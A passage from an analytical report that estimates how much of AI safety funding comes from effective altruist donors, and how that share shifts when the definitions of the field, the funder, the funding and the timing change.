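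The founders' and employees' pledges and the company's match are worth about $178 billion at the offer price, and a small share of that would greatly increase AI safety funding. If the donors gave away a tenth of the total each year and a tenth of those gifts went to AI safety, the field would receive about $1.8 billion a year, as much as Manifund expects from all funders combined in 2026.

Nobody knows how many of these donors consider themselves effective altruists. The table adds several possible amounts of new money to Manifund's November forecast and shows the narrow share if none of that money is EA-linked and if all of it is.

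| New money for AI safety in a year | Narrow share if none is EA-linked | Narrow share if all is EA-linked |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5bn | 55% | 77% |
| $1.8bn | 36% | 85% |
| $5bn | 19% | 92% |

The Associated Press describes the new donors' priorities as an open question. Forlini writes that many people drawn to EA have gone to work at the leading AI companies, and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan recalls that, as doctoral students, he and Dario Amodei discussed which charities do the most good. But according to the Treasury Secretary, at least one co-founder will soon donate to a US government savings programme for children.

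Much of the money may pass through Coefficient Giving, and it would then count as EA-linked if compilers classify advised giving by organisation. Berger said in July that he did not expect Coefficient Giving to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role" in the new philanthropy. If half of the $1.8 billion went through Coefficient Giving and the rest through groups with no EA ties, the narrow share would be 60%.

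## How the share changes when the definitions change

Much of the disagreement about EA's share is about past years. The narrow count gives 50% for 2023 and 88% for 2025, but other definitions are also reasonable. The table below shows how changing one definition at a time affects the share. All the shares are calculations.

| What changes | 2023, narrow count | 2023, broad count | 2025, narrow count | 2025, broad count |
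|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 79% | 88% | 98% |
| Field: add the established foundations' AI money ($40m in 2023, $100m in 2025) | 36% | 57% | 75% | 83% |
| Funder: treat Longview's money as non-EA | 50% | 79% | 78% | 88% |
| Funding: add company safety teams and academic research ($43m in 2023, $58m to $237m in 2025) | 35% | 56% | 62% to 80% | 69% to 89% |
| Timing: spread one large grant over the years it covers | 51% | 80% | 88% | 98% |

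The Longview row shows no change for 2023 because the tally for that year leaves Longview out.

### Where extreme risk ends and AI ethics begins

Campos and Schiff define the sector they study as the people and organisations that "seek to mitigate extreme AI-related risks through and with private philanthropy". Extreme risks are severe to catastrophic harms, up to human extinction, from sources such as AI-enabled biological weapons or AI systems that escape human control. Campos and Schiff treat AI ethics as a separate movement.

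A definition based on purpose classifies grants by what the funder or organisation is trying to achieve. Suppose one foundation pays for interpretability research because it wants banks to explain why they refuse loans, and another pays for the same experiments because it fears that an advanced AI could deceive its developers. Only the second grant counts as AI safety funding under this definition. EA-linked funders usually say they want to reduce catastrophic risk, so the definition includes their grants more readily than other funders' grants for similar work.

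Campos and Schiff list privacy, manipulation, misinformation, independent auditing and job losses among the issues that people in both communities may work on.

The dispute began over priorities. Some people in AI ethics consider talk of extinction overblown, even pseudoscientific, and a distraction from the harm that existing systems do. Some people in AI safety think the risks they study are so large that this harm matters much less.

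Campos and Schiff describe how public quarrels then deepened the division. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, left Google in 2023 and warned about AI's dangers. Ethics researchers criticised him for not speaking up two years earlier, when Google pushed out the researcher Timnit Gebru after asking her not to publish a paper on the problems of large language models. Gebru later founded the DAIR Institute. She had wanted to start a "Slow AI" movement, yet she severely criticised a safety group's call for a pause in AI development because it emphasised extinction.

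Campos and Schiff also cite a proposal by Prunkl and Whittlestone to replace the single division with four questions: which AI capabilities someone worries about, whether the harm is present or future, how certain it is, and how severe it is. A project on AI-assisted cyberattacks could address a present, well-documented problem that might still become catastrophic. Such a project has some features of each side of the division, and a compiler who has to put the whole grant in one column loses that information.

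Even compilers who set out to count the same field disagree about which groups belong in it. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a count of people working on AI safety, includes 15 people each at the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which both study AI's effects on society. AI Now is also among the first grantees of Humanity AI, the established foundations' $500 million coalition, and most tallies of AI safety money would leave that grant out. When a reader questioned the figures for such "broader" groups, the compiler replied that they had guessed what fraction of each group's staff worked on AI safety, and might have guessed too high.

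### Adding the established foundations

Adding Humanity AI's average of $100 million a year to the 2025 total lowers the narrow share from 88% to 75%.

Spreading the coalition's money evenly across years probably assigns too much of it to 2025. According to the MacArthur Foundation, members planned to start making their own grants that autumn, and the pooled fund's first grants were planned for 2026. If MacArthur's own $10 million in grants were all the coalition's money for 2025, the narrow share would still be 87%.

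Humanity AI covers only part of the wide field. Four members of the foundations' 2023 coalition (the Democracy Fund, the Heising-Simons Foundation, the Open Society Foundations and the Wallace Global Fund) are not among its founders, and anything they gave to AI work in 2025 would lower the share further. The narrow share for 2025 would drop below half only if the wide field added more than $434 million to the total, over four times Humanity AI's yearly average.

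The 2023 calculation is weaker because nobody stated a period for the earlier coalition's money. MacArthur Foundation's *Ten Foundations Commit to Progress on AI in the Public Interest* describes the members as "already investing more than $200 million", and Ford Foundation's *Philanthropies Launch New Initiative to Ensure AI Advances the Public Interest* describes them as "collectively contributing" that amount. The table above uses an assumed period of five years, the same as Humanity AI's.

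| Period assumed for the $200m | Added to 2023 ($m) | Narrow count | Broad count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five years | 40 | 36% | 57% |
| Two years | 100 | 25% | 40% |
| One year | 200 | 17% | 27% |

Some of that money may also belong in the core field. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *10 Foundations Pool $200 Million for Efforts to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists the misuse of AI and its effects on international security among the coalition's concerns, and MacArthur's list includes AI interpretability. If a quarter of the $40 million went to core-field work, EA's narrow share of the core field in 2023 was 46% rather than 50%.

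Humanity AI's first grants suggest a smaller overlap. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists ten grants of $500,000, three of which went to organisations whose work could partly concern catastrophic risk: the Council on Foreign Relations, the Partnership on AI and the Center for Democracy and Technology. Counting all three in full gives $1.5 million of the $8 million awarded, or 19%. If 19% of the yearly $100 million went to the core field, EA's narrow share of that field in 2025 would fall only from 88% to 86%.

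The word "security" in a foundation's list of priorities can mislead someone compiling these estimates. Humanity AI's founders mention national security, but their examples under that heading are driverless cars and automated credit and lending decisions.

### Moving Longview's clients

Counting all the money that Longview directs as non-EA moves $60 million out of the EA-linked group without changing the 2025 total, so the narrow share falls from 88% to 78%. It would fall to 76% if the calculation instead used the $75 million that Longview now reports for 2025.

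Moving everything is the extreme case. If half the $60 million stayed in the EA-linked group, the narrow share would be 83%.

The same rule should apply to the outside donors whom Coefficient Giving advises, but the 2025 figures probably leave out their money. If those donors gave $50 million to AI safety that year, including it would raise the narrow share to 89% when compilers classify advised money by organisation. If compilers instead classify it by donor, and treat these donors and Longview's clients as outsiders, the share would be 71%. The two methods would then differ by 18 points, compared with 11 when Longview is the only adviser in the figures.

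Longview expected to advise on about $10 million in 2023. Adding that sum to the tally gives a narrow share of 55% if the money counts as EA and 46% if it doesn't. The share for that year depends far more on how the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is classified. By 2025, Coefficient Giving had grown so much that moving SFF into the EA-linked group adds only six percentage points.

### Adding company teams and academic research

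The table below shows the staff numbers and salaries McAleese used in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* for his $32 million estimate for company safety teams. He doubled the salaries to estimate total expenses, based on the tax returns of two nonprofits. Total expenses were 1.6 times wages at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and 3.3 times wages at Redwood Research.

| Company | Safety staff | Median salary | Cost per person | Yearly cost ($m) |
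|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 5 to 20 | $200,000 | $400,000 | 1.6 to 15 |
| OpenAI | 5 to 20 | $290,000 | $600,000 | 2.9 to 20 |
| Anthropic | 10 to 40 | $360,000 | $600,000 | 6.2 to 32 |
| Conjecture | 5 to 15 | $150,000 | $300,000 | 1.2 to 5.5 |

The middle of each staff range gives a total of about $30 million, close to McAleese's $32 million. His overall range, $19 million to $54 million, is narrower than the sum of the companies' low and high figures, about $12 million to $73 million, presumably because an overestimate for one company can offset an underestimate for another in the model. That is reasonable for random errors, but the errors wouldn't offset each other if he had undercounted the staff at all four companies.

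McAleese estimates academic funding at $11 million for 2023, made up of $10 million from the US National Science Foundation's safety programme and about $1 million for other research that EA funders did not pay for. He kept the second figure low because he thought EA funders already supported most academic safety groups. He also cites a much higher estimate, which puts academia's contribution at roughly the same size as EA's. It includes university research on related topics, such as making AI systems robust. There is so much of this research that its contribution is substantial even when heavily discounted for being only partly relevant.

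Adding the $32 million and the $11 million raises the 2023 total from $102 million to $145 million and lowers the narrow share from 50% to 35%. With McAleese's range for the companies, the share is between 31% and 39%. If academia instead contributed as much as the funders in the narrow count, the share would be 28%. Open Philanthropy paid for a quarter of the National Science Foundation programme, but excluding that quarter changes the share by only about one percentage point.

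The 35% is no longer a share of philanthropy, but EA donors' share of all these resources for AI safety.

### Newer estimates for the companies

McAleese's company figures are old, and he called them conservative because companies probably spend much more on computing than nonprofits do. The companies have also grown. The three largest in his table had about 3,150 employees in total, while the four companies in a 2026 count had more than 11,000.

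The newer headcounts differ widely. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 40 people in technical safety at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Readers thought these numbers were too low, and one put Google DeepMind's team at more than 40. The compiler had estimated the numbers from research agendas and publications, and acknowledged that many other employees might work on safety part of the time.

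According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson counted far more people, about 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of their workforce. About 200 were at OpenAI, more than 13 times the number of technical staff in the other count. Olson calls her estimate rough in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026). The counts probably differ so much because they use different definitions of a safety job. For example, only one may include people who stop customers from misusing a chatbot.

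The three teams in the lower count cost $45 million a year at McAleese's cost per person. Olson's 373 people cost $224 million at $600,000 each. The lower count also lists about 130 people in university groups, who would add $13 million at an assumed $100,000 each, though EA funders pay for some of them. Together, these figures give the table's 2025 range of 62% to 80%.

Even the higher figure may leave out most of the computing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports the company's estimate for the week of 13 to 20 July 2026. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. Neither source gives the fraction that goes to research. If half did, safety work at this one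 company would receive 6% of that half, or $1.2 billion a year. Adding this to the forecast for 2026 would lower EA's narrow share from 70% to 43%. If only a quarter went to research, safety work would receive $600 million, and the share would be 53%.

One week may not represent a whole year, and Anthropic decided for itself what counted as safety work. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says that it plans to bring in outside evaluators to monitor such figures and that it expects the numbers to change if AI companies agree to slow down.

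*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* instead measures safety's share of the companies' research publications. The author warns that this measure has only a doubtful connection to what they want to know. It also can't be converted into dollars, because a paper that took a few days counts the same as one that needed months of computing.

### Counting awards or spending

Timing has the smallest effect in the table. The 2023 row uses Open Philanthropy's 2021 award to the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Adding that year's $2.2 million in spending raises the narrow share by one percentage point.

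The effect is larger in the year of the award. The earlier calculation for 2021, which excluded Vitalik Buterin's gift to the Future of Life Institute, gave a narrow share of 61%. If the $40 million of EA money in that calculation included the whole award, spreading the award across years would lower the share to 55%.

For 2025, the test uses Coefficient Giving's three-year award of about $28.7 million to FAR.AI. Spreading the award over its three years removes $19 million from the 2025 total, but the narrow share falls by less than half a percentage point.

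Someone compiling an estimate would normally spread every multi-year grant over the years it covers, not just one. Coefficient Giving reports $168 million for its AI work in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. If grantees spent each year's awards evenly over two years, starting in the year of the award, they spent about $260 million in 2025. Using that figure instead of $351 million lowers the narrow share from 87% to 84%. This overstates the drop a little because it doesn't spread other funders' grants.

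Timing was much more important in 2017, when spreading the very large OpenAI grant lowered Open Philanthropy's share by 11 points.

### Which choices matter most

The effect of each choice depends on how much money it involves and on what happens to that money. If *s* is the EA share, *T* is the total and *x* is the amount in question, the share falls by:

- *x* ÷ *T* if the compiler reclassifies EA money as non-EA
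- *sx* ÷ (*T* + *x*) if the compiler adds money from outside EA
- (1 − *s*)*x* ÷ (*T* − *x*) if the compiler moves EA money to another year

For $50 million in 2025, the share falls by 8.8, 7.2 and 1.1 points under these formulas. Timing has little effect because almost all the money that year was EA-linked, so removing some of it shrinks the numerator and denominator by almost the same proportion. With a share near 50%, as in 2023, moving $10 million of EA money to another year would have about the same effect as adding $10 million from outside.

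For 2025, the four choices rank as follows:

1. **What counts as funding** lowers the narrow share by 8 to 26 points, and could lower it much further if company computing counts.
2. **The field** lowers it by 13 points with Humanity AI's yearly average.
3. **The funder** lowers it by 11 points if Longview's clients count as outsiders.
4. **Timing** lowers it by less than half a point for the FAR.AI grant, and by about three points if all of Coefficient Giving's grants are spread over two years.

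The definition of the field therefore changes the share most, as long as the share covers only philanthropy. The definition of the funder could matter more, though, because the two effects differ by only two or three percentage points and the $100 million is an average of promised money.

How SFF is classified changes the 2023 share by 29 percentage points, more than anything else in the main table. Only counting the foundations' whole $200 million in 2023 would change it more, by 33 points.

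If the total also includes the established foundations and Longview's clients count as outsiders, the narrow share for 2025 falls to 66%. The combined fall is slightly smaller than the sum of the falls from each change alone, because Longview's $60 million is a smaller part of the larger total.

### The case for each boundary

The best argument for counting only the core field is that it shows who else funds research on catastrophic AI risk, which helps estimate what would happen to that research if EA donors left. Humanity AI's $500,000 for Student Defense, which helps colleges adopt AI responsibly, could not replace a lost grant for studying deceptive AI systems. Including it would make the research look less dependent on EA donors than it is.

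Some recipients would also object to being included under the wider definition. For example, counting Humanity AI's grant to DAIR as AI safety money would group the institute with a movement whose priorities its founder has publicly attacked.

The wide field has no clear boundary either. A generous count could include the $40.5 million that the OpenAI Foundation gave to community organisations in 2025, although the grants were unrestricted and some recipients may do little work on AI. Including them would lower the narrow share from 75% to 71%.

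The best argument for using the wide field is that the people being counted largely wrote the core definition. Campos and Schiff credit the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute with most of the early influential writing on AI risk, and Open Philanthropy later funded both. The Centre for Effective Altruism published the first tally, and the count of safety staff used data from the training programme MATS, an Open Philanthropy grantee. This doesn't make the definition wrong, but it makes EA's large share less surprising, because a movement that decides which risks count as "AI safety" and then funds work on them will supply most of the money.

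Campos and Schiff also report the criticism that the safety field is a "near-monoculture". Studying only the core field is a poor way to test this, because its definition already excludes many people who think differently about AI's dangers.

This objection is strongest for work that both communities do. A foundation may fund independent audits of AI models because it worries about discrimination, while an EA-linked funder may fund them because it worries about catastrophe. If the auditors use the same methods, a compiler who counts only the second grant is measuring the funders' motives as well as the supply of safety work. Sorting grants by the work they fund would fix this without including every grant for journalism or the arts, but someone would have to read each grant.

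The core field is still the better boundary for judging how much research on catastrophic risk depends on EA, preferably with shared work such as audits included, whoever funds it. A claim that EA dominates philanthropy concerned with AI's harms has to be measured against the wide field, because that philanthropy also includes work on discrimination and lost jobs.
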